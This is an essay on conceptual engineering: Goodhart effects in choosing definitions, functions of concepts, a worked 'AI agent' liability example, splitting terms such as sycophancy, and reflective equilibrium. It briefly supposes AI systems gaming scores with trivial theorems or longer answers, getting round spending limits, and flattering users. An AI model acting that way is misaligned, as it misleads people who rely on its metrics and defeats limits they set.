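In extremal Goodhart, a pattern that holds for ordinary cases fails at the extremes. Among definitions that people have written, the more widely used ones may well tend to be better. But a program that searches for the most usable concept might return "is identical to itself", which can be used in any theorem.

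Causal Goodhart is the mistake of assuming that raising a measure will produce the quality it usually accompanies. Good definitions attract results because they are useful, but paying people to publish results about a bad definition won't make it useful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. A chatbot's longer answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length can make answers longer without making them better.

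In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the score. An AI system that is rewarded for the number of results could write a hundred trivial corollaries of its own definition. Judge models can be gamed too, and so can more sophisticated scores. Aksenov and colleagues show this for one of their own, the length of a theorem's proof divided by the length of its statement. For any number k, there is a theorem stating that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the statement can be short, but the length of its proof must grow at least as fast as the square root of k. A program could produce endless theorems of this kind, all with enormous scores and almost none of any interest.

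Luck can account for a large part of a winning score. Suppose each of 1,000 definitions has a true value V and a score V + E, where E is an independent measurement error. V and E are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we know only that a definition's score is m, the expected values of V and E are both m/2, because the two have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way.

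The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages about √2 × 3.24, or 4.58. On average, half of that score, 2.29, is the winning definition's true value, and the other half is error. A true value of 2.29 is much better than the average of 0 for a definition picked at random, but worse than the average of 3.24 for the definition with the highest true value.

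*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign because a higher score still means a higher expected value. When values and errors are independent and normally distributed, true value accounts for a/(a + b) of a very high score, where a is the variance of the values and b is the variance of the errors. If b were a quarter of a, errors would account for only a fifth of the winning score.

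Choosing the highest-scoring definition is riskier when errors are occasionally very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values, a higher score can go with a lower value among the top scorers. This seems a realistic worry for definitions, because a loophole can add far more to a score than ordinary luck. Suppose one of the 1,000 definitions gains 10 extra points from a loophole. It will almost certainly win, although its expected value is about 0, the same as a random pick's.

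### Three guards

One guard is to score the winner again on problems that played no part in the selection. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, its average score falls from 4.58 to 2.29, which is its true value. People then know roughly how good the definition is, but rescoring doesn't improve it. And if they keep trying winners until one does well on the new problems, those problems become part of the selection too.

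Combining several measures can improve the choice itself, as Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest but don't test. In the example, the average true value of the winner depends on how many equally reliable measures people average, and on whether the measures make the same mistakes:

| Measures averaged | All errors independent | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.45 |
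| 4 | 2.90 | 2.54 |
| No limit | 3.24 | 2.65 |

If half of the error variance is common to all the measures, even an unlimited number of them is no more accurate than two measures with independent errors. Ten measures that all favour broad definitions would therefore add little. Combining different kinds of measures, such as compression gain and success at predicting which answers cost users money, is better. Gangloff found some evidence for this with theorems. Computable features ranked 78% of pairs correctly, a judge model that saw only the statements ranked 76%, and the two together ranked 81%.

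Neither guard stops a loophole that works on every problem and every measure. For example, "is identical to itself" could be added to the hidden theorems as easily as to the visible ones. But it would fail a prediction test, because it applies to every answer a chatbot gives and so can't help anyone tell the harmful answers from the rest.

Delayed scoring means waiting to count how often other people use a definition. It is hard to tailor a definition to problems that nobody has posed yet, and excluding the author's own uses removes the easiest way to cheat. But people may keep using a mediocre definition because so much already depends on it, so a high count after five years can partly reflect early adoption.

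Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. A company that has to report next month how often its chatbot deceives people could likewise adopt a definition now, publish the predictions it expects the definition to support, and set a date for checking them. It should also keep the chatbot's original answers so it can recalculate the old rates if it later changes the definition.

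## Judging a concept by whether it does its job

In many countries, people legally become adults on their eighteenth birthday. Biologists and psychologists would gain little from a concept with such an exact boundary, because hardly anything changes in a person that day. But it suits a shopkeeper deciding whether to sell someone wine, because anyone can apply it in seconds by reading the date of birth on an ID card.

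According to function-based accounts, a revised concept succeeds if it fulfils the function that the concept has or should have. A concept's function is what having and using it does for its users. This can be practical, such as helping people sell wine legally or decide who pays for a mistake. Pinder also judges concepts by people's goals, but only by theoretical ones, such as explaining more.

### Where functions come from

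Haslanger distinguishes three ways of asking what gender is. People can ask what their ordinary concept is, what kind of thing they actually track when they use the word, or what they need such a concept for and which concept would serve that purpose best. She takes the third approach, which philosophers now usually call ameliorative. One of her aims is to identify and explain persistent inequalities between females and males.

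Haslanger defines a "woman" as someone whom society subordinates because of supposed signs of a female role in reproduction. The definition also requires the dominant ideology to treat people with those signs as suited to subordinate positions. A female whom nobody subordinates in this way is not a woman by this definition. Haslanger denies that such a person would be a counterexample, because she wants a category for understanding and fighting oppression.

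That reply is fair, but her definition still has to help with the purpose she chose. A researcher who used it to find out what share of women are subordinate would get the answer 100% without collecting any data. Haslanger can avoid this problem because she keeps the words "female" and "male" to describe the inequalities. Someone who borrowed only her definition of "woman" would lose the means to ask the important question of what share of females are subordinate.

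Thomasson's *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics* proposes three steps for this kind of work. The first is to find out what an existing concept does for people, much as a programmer works out what a piece of malware does without knowing who wrote it. The second is to decide which functions the concept should serve from now on, and the third is to choose the rules of use that would best serve them.

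One of Thomasson's examples is death. People use this concept to decide when to stop medical treatment, arrange a funeral and start paying survivors' benefits. Artificial ventilation cast doubt on the old criterion, the end of breathing and circulation. Some doctors wanted to redefine death so that they could remove organs sooner and transplant them more successfully. Bernard Gert and two colleagues, whose analysis Thomasson draws on, object that these doctors ignored the concept's role in social life outside medicine.

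Other philosophers look for a concept's function in its history. For Mona Simion, an effect is a concept's function if the concept had that effect in the past, people benefited from it, and the benefit helps to explain why they still have the concept. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A new concept has no such history, so Simion and Kelp's *Conceptual Innovation, Function First* (2020) adds designed functions, which are the ones the concept's designers intend. If the concept then spreads because of its effects, it acquires a function in the historical sense too. Bueno objects in *Conceptual engineering* that this leaves Simion and Kelp without a specific mechanism for producing new concepts.

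Jennifer Nado wants philosophers to engineer classification procedures, which are rules for sorting things, and to judge them mainly by how well they work. For example, a librarian who shelves books by subject instead of colour helps readers find what they want sooner, even though the librarian hasn't discovered a truth about books.

*Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem* (Queloz 2022) starts from what people care about now. In Queloz's sense, a concept has a function if using it, when things go well, has an effect that helps to satisfy a present concern of its users. History can only reveal the concerns that shaped a concept, and people may no longer share them. His account also works for concepts that nobody has used yet, so it suits a definition that an AI system has just written.

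### Two jobs for "AI agent"

These philosophers disagree about where a concept's function comes from, but their accounts suggest much the same procedure for comparing definitions. The procedure is to identify who uses the concept, state what they need, predict what will change if they adopt each definition, and compare the results.

Suppose lawmakers want to define "AI agent" in order to decide who pays when software causes a loss. Engineers at a testing laboratory want to define it in order to predict what a system will do. An AI system offers them two definitions:

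- **Liability definition:** an AI agent is software that can spend people's money or change their records without a person approving each action.
- **Behaviour definition:** an AI agent is software that usually finds another way to the same result when something blocks its first attempt.

| System | Liability definition | Behaviour definition |
|---|---|---|
| A script that pays every invoice in a folder on Fridays | yes | no |
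| A travel assistant that books flights and tries another airline when one is full | yes | yes |
| A coding assistant that tries one fix after another, but needs a person's approval to run each one | no | yes |
| A spelling checker | no | no |

Calling the invoice script an AI agent sounds odd. But if the script sends a customer's money to a fraudster, the customer needs compensation however simple the script is, so the lawmakers might accept the odd usage or choose another word.

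Customers, the companies that run the software, and courts will use the lawmakers' concept. They need to find out quickly who has to pay, preferably without hiring an expert to examine the software. If the liability definition does its job, two judges who apply it separately should usually agree, customers should get their money back sooner, and companies should take more care.

The engineers need to know which systems are likely to get round a restriction, such as a spending limit. They should test the definition's predictions on a task they didn't use to classify the systems, because otherwise the test would be circular.

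Both groups could test both definitions. The lawmakers could give 60 made-up claims to pairs of judges, and the engineers could give 100 systems a new task with a spending limit. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Test | Liability definition | Behaviour definition |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which both judges agree whether the software is an agent | 52 of 60 | 39 of 60 |
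| Systems whose behaviour the definition predicts correctly | 54 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

To see where the second row comes from, suppose that 40 of the 100 systems get round the limit. Under the behaviour definition, 50 systems are agents, and 35 of them get round the limit, compared with 5 of the other 50. An engineer who predicts that all the agents will get round it and the others won't is right about 35 + 45 = 80 systems. Under the liability definition, 50 systems are also agents, but only 22 of them get round the limit, compared with 18 of the others, so the engineer is right about 22 + 32 = 54. The engineer would do better by predicting that no system gets round the limit, which would be right about 60.

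Each definition does its own job better than the other would, so the lawmakers and engineers have little reason to look for a compromise and could use two concepts.

A trial could also reveal side effects. Under the liability definition, a company might add a button that makes customers approve every payment, and most of them would soon click it without reading. The software would no longer count as an agent, but it would be no safer. To detect this, the lawmakers should count everyone's losses before and after the law, including losses from software that the definition no longer covers. They should also test rival definitions within the same law, because a definition of "agent" makes nobody liable until a law attaches consequences to it.

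A trial can't settle who ought to bear the loss. Evidence about which rule prevents the most losses would help, but people might still think it unfair to charge a small company for an error it couldn't have foreseen. They have to argue about whether that is fair when they state what the concept is for.

### From a need to a measurement

Agreement between judges is easy to measure, but judges can agree on a ruling that helps nobody. The share of losses that customers recover within a year would be closer to what the lawmakers want. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) propose a way to justify such a choice of measure when assessing AI systems. People first choose a conception, a specific interpretation of a broad concept such as fairness, that best fulfils the concept's function in the situation. Then they turn that conception into something measurable.

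Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. One measure of fairness is whether the bank lends to the same share of each group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 80 in the first group could repay a loan but only 50 in the second. If the bank lends to 70 people in each group, at least 20 borrowers in the second group will default, even if the bank knows exactly who can repay. Lydia Liu and colleagues found in simulations that the damage from such defaults can outweigh the benefit of giving a disadvantaged group more loans.

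In earlier work, Buijsman argued for a different measure, based on John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. On this view, the most important mistakes are those that harm applicants most, which here are loans they can't repay. The bank should therefore look at what share of the people who can't repay get a loan anyway. In the example, that is 20 out of 50 in the second group and possibly none out of 20 in the first. In medicine, a missed illness may do more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital might need a different measure.

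This is a good model for measuring deception. A company that wants to protect users from expensive mistakes should give more weight to a lie about a pension than to a lie about a film. But the loan argument supports its measure better than it supports Rawls's conception, on which the measure is based. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that they adopt this conception because it is influential, without defending it.

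Their other example, from work by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, is insurance, whose function is to share costs. If people should share all their risks, as they often do in health insurance, everyone should pay the same premium. If only people with similar risks should share the cost of bad luck, groups that cause more accidents should pay more. A young driver and an older one could agree that insurance is for sharing costs and still disagree about which premiums are fair. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp advise assessors to state which conception they chose and why. That lets others see what they disagree about, but it doesn't give them a way to resolve it.

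### Too many functions, and bad ones

Cappelen objects that a concept has so many effects in different contexts that picking one as its function looks arbitrary. Saying that the function of "salmon" is to let us talk about salmon avoids this problem, but it gives us no guidance on how to improve the concept. *Truth and Ethics in a Pragmatist Functional Metaphysics* describes identifying and assessing a concept's functions as the most pressing question for conceptual engineers.

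Thomasson replies that varied use doesn't rule out a stable function. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, but we can still say what screwdrivers are for. She adds that many words have a function other than picking out a kind of thing. For example, number words may let scientists state in one sentence a law that would otherwise need infinitely many sentences.

Her reply works better for screwdrivers than for "agent", because estate agents, economists and biologists use that word for quite different purposes. Philosophers who want to answer Strawson's objection by showing that old and new concepts share a function need to identify that function. But the lawmakers only have to name a need and find out which definition serves it better. They can do that without knowing what function the word "agent" has in general, or whether it has one.

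A more serious problem is that a concept can serve a harmful purpose well. Thomasson gives the example of racial concepts that lent false scientific legitimacy to oppression. Making them better at this would have been worse for almost everyone. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore separate a concept's actual function from its normative function, the function that makes it worth having. Queloz counts only concerns that people would endorse on reflection, which excludes those that depend on deception or an easily corrected mistake.

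In the liability case, a company might prefer a definition under which the software is the responsible agent, so that no person or business has to pay. The definition could serve the company very well, and its managers might still endorse their concern for profit however long they reflected on it. Including the customers who lose money among the users whose needs count is a better safeguard than relying on reflection. But someone has to decide which users count, and the company will probably want to influence that decision.

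### Why should anyone accept it?

Even if a definition serves its purpose, people can ask why it should guide their own thinking. Queloz calls this the authority problem. He thinks greater precision or consistency solves it only for people who already want those things, such as logicians. Wittgenstein made a similar point with the example of someone who asks for a bread knife and is given a razor blade because it is sharper.

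Queloz's main example is a debate about liberty. Ronald Dworkin wanted to define liberty and equality so that they could never conflict. Bernard Williams replied that a law can be just and still reduce some people's liberty, and that it is disrespectful to tell them they've misunderstood the word. Dworkin's definition would make our concepts tidier, but we would still want both liberty and equality and sometimes be unable to have them together.

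Instead, Queloz recommends an argument of this form:

1. You have a certain concern.
2. You can satisfy it better by using this concept than by doing without it.
3. So you have some reason to use the concept.

The reason applies only to people who have the concern, and other concerns may outweigh it. A concept can therefore have authority for one group but not another. In the liability case, the company and its customers want different people to pay, but both may want courts to be predictable. A clear definition would then have some authority for both, even though one side will dislike the result.

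In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) says he is looking for "reasons for reasons". Once a court uses the liability definition, the fact that nobody approved a payment becomes a reason to make the company pay. The customers' need for compensation is a reason to treat that fact as a reason.

Judging a concept by its usefulness doesn't replace truth with convenience, because both what a concept applies to and whether it is useful depend on the world. Whether the invoice script can pay without approval depends on how the script works, even if the company would like a different answer. Thomasson gives the example of a child with a severe nut allergy. A concept of nuts that covered everything with "nut" in its name would include doughnuts and leave out almonds, so it would be unsafe for the child even if people found it convenient.

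Another worry is that a concept's usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for using it. Someone who does the right thing only because it is useful seems to have missed the point of morality. Queloz answers that a concept can be useful because its users don't think about its usefulness. People whose concept of honesty makes them value honesty for its own sake can probably trust each other more than if they calculated the benefits every time.

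### Merit and uptake

A concept's merit is how well it would serve its users, and its uptake is how widely people adopt it. A mediocre definition of "AI agent" could spread because a large company used it in its contracts, while a better one in a journal went unread. Simion and Kelp's account makes merit and uptake harder to separate, since it holds that a designed concept acquires a historical function only if its effects cause it to spread. Counting the people who have adopted a definition measures only uptake, so researchers should measure merit by comparing people who use the definition with similar people who don't, as in the trial with the judges.

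Cappelen doubts that anyone can do much to control whether people adopt a new meaning for a word. He thinks a word's meaning depends partly on its history and on how a whole community uses it, and that nobody fully understands or controls these influences. Philosophers can propose a new meaning for "agent" without changing what the word means in English.

Max Deutsch turns this into a dilemma. Conceptual engineers who want to change what a word means in the language most people speak have no known method for doing so. They can immediately change what they themselves mean by the word, just by saying so, but this is nothing new or important. Wierenga (2022), in *Practical and Normative Challenges for the Serious Conceptual Engineer*, discusses the dilemma and holds that a serious conceptual engineer must aim to change concepts that large groups use.

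That seems too demanding. Many useful changes affect more than one person's private use but less than the whole English language. The International Astronomical Union adopted its definition of "planet" by a vote, and a legislature can define "AI agent" for the purposes of one law, whatever the word means in conversation. Nado's classification procedures fit such cases well, because an institution can adopt a new rule for sorting things without changing the meaning of any word. Such a rule is easy to adopt, but it still matters if it determines who gets compensation.

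Low adoption can still count against a concept that its users need to share. A laboratory could benefit from the behaviour definition even if nobody else used it, but the liability definition would be of little use if every court in the country used a different one.

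## Offering several precise concepts for one vague term

If courts and engineers need different definitions of "AI agent", each group could keep its own. Carnap proposed a similar solution in 1945 for "probability", whose meaning philosophers and mathematicians had disputed for decades.

### Two concepts of probability

John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys took probability to be a logical relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it. Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach took it to be how often something happens in the long run. As Chen explains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Carnap started by asking what each side was trying to define, rather than by comparing their definitions. He sorted phrases such as "credibility", "degree of belief" and "relative frequency" into two groups and concluded that "probability" had two explicanda. He called degree of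 confirmation probability₁ and long-run relative frequency probability₂.

Suppose nobody has tossed a bent coin or knows which side the bend favours. The evidence supports heads and tails equally, so the probability₁ of heads is 0.5. If the coin would land heads in 60% of a very long series of tosses, the probability₂ of heads is 0.6. After 1,000 tosses with about 600 heads, the probability₁ of heads on the new evidence is close to 0.6, and the probability₂ has not changed. Keynes and von Mises could have accepted all of these numbers, and Carnap called the controversy between their schools futile.

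That was too optimistic, because some of the disagreement was substantive, not just verbal. In 1950, Carnap still hoped to define a single correct degree of confirmation by logic alone. Someone who denies that logic and evidence fix a single number for probability₁ rejects that view, not just his use of a word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap later worked with ever larger classes of confirmation measures, and most Bayesian philosophers of science now speak of rational degrees of belief instead.

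People who agree to split a concept can also disagree about where to split it. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, thought Carnap was right to distinguish two concepts of probability but hadn't chosen quite the right two. Lewis preferred degree of belief to degree of confirmation, and chance to relative frequency. Chance and relative frequency differ, for example, when a coin is tossed once and then melted down. The coin had a chance of landing heads, but there is no long run of tosses in which to measure a frequency.

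### Dropping the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers gives a general method for finding out how much of a disagreement is about a word. The people involved stop using the word and try to state something they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, this means that settling the new disagreement either way should also lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. If they find such a disagreement, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they can't, it probably was.

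Chalmers recommends what he calls the subscript gambit for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They may then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which is a better question than the one they started with. Or they may agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and freedom₂ would be more so, in which case their dispute is over.

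The same method works for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily or flatter them. Suppose a company updates its chatbot. One tester says it is less sycophantic now, because it no longer accepts users' mistakes. Another says it is as sycophantic as ever, because it still calls every question brilliant. Let sycophancy₁ be agreeing with false claims and sycophancy₂ be excessive praise. The testers agree that sycophancy₁ fell and sycophancy₂ didn't. If they still disagree about which harms users more, they can look for evidence.

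Someone might object that they still don't know which of the two concepts is really sycophancy. Chalmers replies that once people agree on everything else about the two, the only question left is how to use the word. He would rather ask which roles people want a concept to play and what can play them. He expects that most philosophical terms have several useful concepts near them, and that it matters little which one gets the name.

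Replacing a vague word with more precise ones doesn't always settle a dispute. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people who gave it up couldn't state their moral disagreements, though these might be real. Chalmers thinks that only very basic concepts cause this problem in English. Distinguishing two senses of "murder" or "torture" also doesn't end an argument over whether the word applies to an act, because the answer affects what courts and the public do about it.

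The book chapter *Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that the method is helpful but denies that it is an account of conceptual engineering. One objection is that Chalmers assumes people control what their words mean. This objection seems weak against a new label like "sycophancy₁", which has no earlier use to interfere with it. The other objection is that he has no theory of what makes two people's claims concern the same topic. This objection matters more, because without such a theory it is hard to tell when an answer about freedom₁ changes the subject.

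### When to split a concept

One reason to split a concept is that its parts support different generalizations. "Jade" covers two minerals with different chemical compositions, so chemists can say more about each mineral than about jade. Machery makes a similar argument in *Doing without Concepts* about the psychological notion of a concept, which he thinks covers several kinds of thing with little in common. In *Splitting Concepts*, an online discussion of his view, he explains that a natural kind should yield many generalizations that hold because of causal mechanisms, and that sharing one important property isn't enough.

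Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for different mechanisms behind sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, which is agreeing with a user who is right. They used arithmetic problems and simple factual questions, and kept only those the model got right when the user offered no opinion. This ruled out cases where the model agreed with a mistake because it didn't know the right answer.

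For each behaviour, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) over examples with the behaviour, then over examples without it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction w. They then changed the activations h while the model was running:

h′ = h + αw

If w captures the behaviour, a positive α should make it more common and a negative α less common. In Qwen3-30B, the main model tested, pushing along one direction changed the intended behaviour strongly and the other two behaviours very little. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

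The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the model's early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The model's answer can be the same in both cases, since it repeats what the user said, but its later layers represent agreeing with a truth differently from agreeing with a mistake.

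This is good evidence that training could reduce sycophantic agreement without reducing sycophantic praise, so researchers should measure the two separately. But separate directions aren't enough to justify splitting a concept. A model can probably also distinguish agreeing about arithmetic from agreeing about geography, and nobody needs two words for those unless they behave differently in ways people care about.

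It also makes sense to split a vague term into several concepts when people use it for different purposes. Biologists who study how interbreeding shapes evolution can define a species as a group whose members produce fertile offspring together. That definition doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually, but biologists can still classify those by common descent.

Different purposes justify a split only if no single concept serves them all well. Let A(c) and B(c) be the scores of a concept c on tests for two purposes. The gain from using two concepts is

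gain = max A(c) + max B(c) − max [A(c) + B(c)].

The table applies this to the invented results for "AI agent" from the previous section and adds a compromise definition, also invented.

| Choice | Judges agree | Predictions are correct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability definition for both jobs | 0.87 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| Behaviour definition for both jobs | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| Compromise definition for both jobs | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.63 |
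| A separate concept for each job | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.67 |

Splitting the term gains 0.22 when the compromise is unavailable but only 0.04 when it is available, and a single shared concept might well be better in that case. People should therefore look for a good compromise before splitting a term. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point on one test is worth as much as a point on the other, which the lawmakers and engineers would have to agree on.

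The gain from splitting a concept can never be negative, because two concepts can always do at least as well as one. If splitting had no drawbacks, people would never have a reason to stop.

### What splitting costs

Comparing things sometimes requires a single concept. Chen wants a definition of intelligence that applies to both humans and AI systems, and warns that using the word in two senses would undermine the comparison. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that debates would be more precise if each facet of intelligence had its own term. Both can be right, because people could still compare a person with a machine on learning speed and on planning, as long as each term meant the same thing for both.

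A general term can also help research before anyone has a good theory. Conix and Chi (2020), in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*, distinguish pluralists, who keep the general term beside the precise ones, from eliminativists, who drop it. They recommend keeping a general term if it helps researchers reach their aims, even when the things it covers have little in common. Classical geneticists, for example, had no overall theory of how genes shape development, but they identified genes by their effects and used mutations to interfere with biological processes. Biologists now use "gene" in at least three ways, and the philosopher Fiona Cowie thinks friction between rival notions of the gene led to new discoveries. A shared term can also hold a research community together. Someone who studies flattery by chatbots might miss useful work on false agreement if nobody called both "sycophancy".

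The new terms may be no clearer than the old one. Machery proposes replacing "concept" with "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory", but *More Splitting Concepts* objects that these terms are too controversial and ambiguous to serve as replacements.

Keeping the old word beside the new ones has a danger of its own, which is that an argument can slide from one sense to another. Consider this argument about fractions:

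1. 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction.
2. The numerator of 1/2 is 1, and the numerator of 2/4 is 2.
3. So 1 = 2.

The first line is true if a fraction is a number, and the second if it is a written expression, but no single sense makes both true. *On Ambiguity* (2026), whose main example is the word "fraction", describes a method for such cases. The method is to replace an ambiguous term t with new terms t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, one for each clear meaning, and ask how this affects what people were saying. Here the argument fails, because 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction₁ (number) but different fractions₂ (expressions), and only fractions₂ have numerators.

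Splitting a term can also protect a bad definition from criticism. Whenever someone finds a counterexample to a definition of deception, a defender could reply that the case belongs to a separate concept, deception₂, and that the next one belongs to deception₃, so no definition would ever fail. A reasonable rule is to accept a new concept only if it supports a prediction about cases other than the one that prompted it.

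Splitting a vague term into useful concepts can lead to further splits. Vennemeyer and colleagues mention a 2026 review that found researchers had already divided sycophancy into many constructs, often with differing definitions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) goes further and looks for subtypes of sycophantic agreement. This may well be worthwhile, but a company that reported twenty kinds of sycophancy could probably always find one that had improved.

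### Using two senses at once

A speaker can benefit from sliding between a word's senses. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) distinguish the innocent flexibility of ordinary words from strategic polysemy, which exploits that flexibility. They are particularly worried about "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses a familiar word that has a narrow technical definition, the audience hears the familiar meaning, and the speaker retreats to the technical one when someone objects.

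LaCroix and colleagues' examples include "agent", "hallucination" and "alignment". To the public, an aligned AI system is one that shares human values. In technical work, "alignment" often refers to something much narrower, such as training a model on people's preferences between answers. A developer can therefore reassure the public by calling a system "aligned" while promising only alignment in the narrower sense. LaCroix and colleagues also discuss a well-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning, but its title says that the method "elicits reasoning".

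LaCroix and colleagues think this can happen without any intention to mislead, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and funders, journalists and investors reward the more exciting reading. They contrast this with Strawson's objection that explication changes the subject, because here speakers benefit from the old and new meanings at the same time.

The examples show that such retreats are possible, but measuring how often audiences are misled would require surveys of what people understand by these words. LaCroix and colleagues also assume that AI systems lack most of what the everyday words imply. That is debatable for "agent", now that some systems work on long software projects with little supervision. Their argument is most convincing when the technical definition is very weak. If an agent is anything that maximizes some utility function, a company could truthfully call its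 spelling checker an agent, and customers would expect far more than the definition requires.

They also deny that caveats, scare quotes and footnotes solve the problem, and recommend plainer terms. In the 1970s, the AI researcher Drew McDermott went further, suggesting that programmers tempted to call a procedure UNDERSTAND call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Subscripts are a milder version of the same idea, but they are easy to lose. Even if a paper carefully measures deception₁, headline writers will drop the subscript.

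### Who chooses the concept

If several concepts can each be satisfactory, a definition can succeed without being better than every alternative. But a law, a benchmark or a safety claim usually has to use one concept, so someone has to choose among them.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much can depend on which definition is chosen. It examines the claim that current systems have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definitions, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests and efficient learning did not. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence about whether the systems replace workers. A sixth position rejected a yes-or-no answer.

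Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so some of the verdicts may be out of date. But the rival definitions measure different things, and better systems won't settle which one a contract or regulation should use.

Aguilera Briones therefore adds an audit of who wrote a definition, who benefits from the results it gives, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check this, and who may revise it. For example, a company that reports a 1% deception rate but counts only lies as deception might have to admit that it chose the definition, ran the test itself and can change the definition whenever it likes. The figure could still be accurate, but customers would know what further questions to ask.

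Pluralism makes the choice of definition explicit, though a critic could say it only moves the dispute from "What is deception?" to "Which concept of deception should we use here?" If the word is left vague, each judge or laboratory still has to choose an interpretation case by case, often without saying which. When a law states its definition, people who dislike the definition can propose an amendment.

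Readers can question a definition only if they notice it. If a benchmark is called "deception" and defines the term in an appendix, most readers will see no sign that its designers chose a definition. If the benchmark counts only false statements that a chatbot makes about its own actions, its designers could say so in the name.

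## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting definitions, cases and theory together

An agreement score compares a definition with a fixed list of verdicts. But someone who tries out a definition of deception may keep the definition and decide that their verdict on the poker player was wrong. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought such revisions could be legitimate. Philosophers now call the goal of his method reflective equilibrium, a state in which people have adjusted their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit each other.

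### Goodman's mutual adjustment

In 1954, Goodman argued that the rules of logic and particular inferences justify each other. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this justification is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

*Conceptual re-engineering* (Brun 2017) illustrates the method with sentences that contain "if". Suppose someone proposes the rule that "if A, then B" and "not A" together imply "not B". It's true that if Aristotle lived before Socrates, he lived in antiquity. Aristotle didn't live before Socrates, so the rule implies that he didn't live in antiquity. But he did live in antiquity, so we have to reject the rule.

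Another rule is that "if A, then B" implies "if A and C, then B". By this rule, if tea will taste fine with sugar in it, it will also taste fine with sugar and diesel oil in it. Most people would reject that inference. But the rule belongs to classical logic, which gives a simple and uniform account of "if", so some logicians keep it and accept the inference.

Goodman saw this as an ordinary case of defining a word that people already use. Their usage guides the definition, which then guides their usage. John Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" in 1971, when he applied it to justice.

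### Revising concepts as a system

Brun argues that explication works in the same way. In practice, people often have to return to Carnap's first step, clarifying the explicandum, after starting the second, even though the two steps look like a fixed sequence. For example, someone might draft one definition of deception that requires the victim to end up with a false belief and another that requires only an attempt to cause one, and only then notice that "deceptive" can mean either.

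Concepts also depend on each other. Suppose an AI system defines an honest person as one who never deceives anyone, and defines deception as causing a false belief. The clerk who misread the timetable would then be dishonest. Each definition might have looked acceptable alone, but few people would accept what they imply together, and changing either one could fix the problem. Brun concludes that people should revise and judge whole systems of concepts.

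This matters for his two-step reading of similarity, in which people first trim the old concept and then replace it. The trimmed concept has to match earlier classifications closely enough to keep the same subject, while the replacement only has to preserve the relations between the concepts.

Goodman's example was geometry, where someone can define a point as a pair of intersecting lines, say a vertical and a horizontal one. Nobody thinks a point is literally two lines, but each definition limits the choices for the next. Once people adopt this one, "to the left of" has to become a relation between pairs of lines, and "to the right of" then has to be its exact reverse.

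### A model that a computer can run

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is only a metaphor. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) replied with a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. The model starts with a pool of N sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, and fixes which sentences imply which. The person's commitments C are the sentences they accept, including negations such as "the clerk doesn't deceive", and their initial commitments are C₀. A theory T is a consistent set of sentences, called its principles, and its content is everything those principles imply.

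Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, describe how well the person is doing:

Account: A(C, T) = 1 − (D/N)²

Systematicity: S(T) = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the content))²

Faithfulness: F(C | C₀) = 1 − (D₀/N)²

D measures the mismatch between the commitments and the theory. It adds 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which the person has no view. D₀ is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed, so new commitments don't reduce faithfulness.

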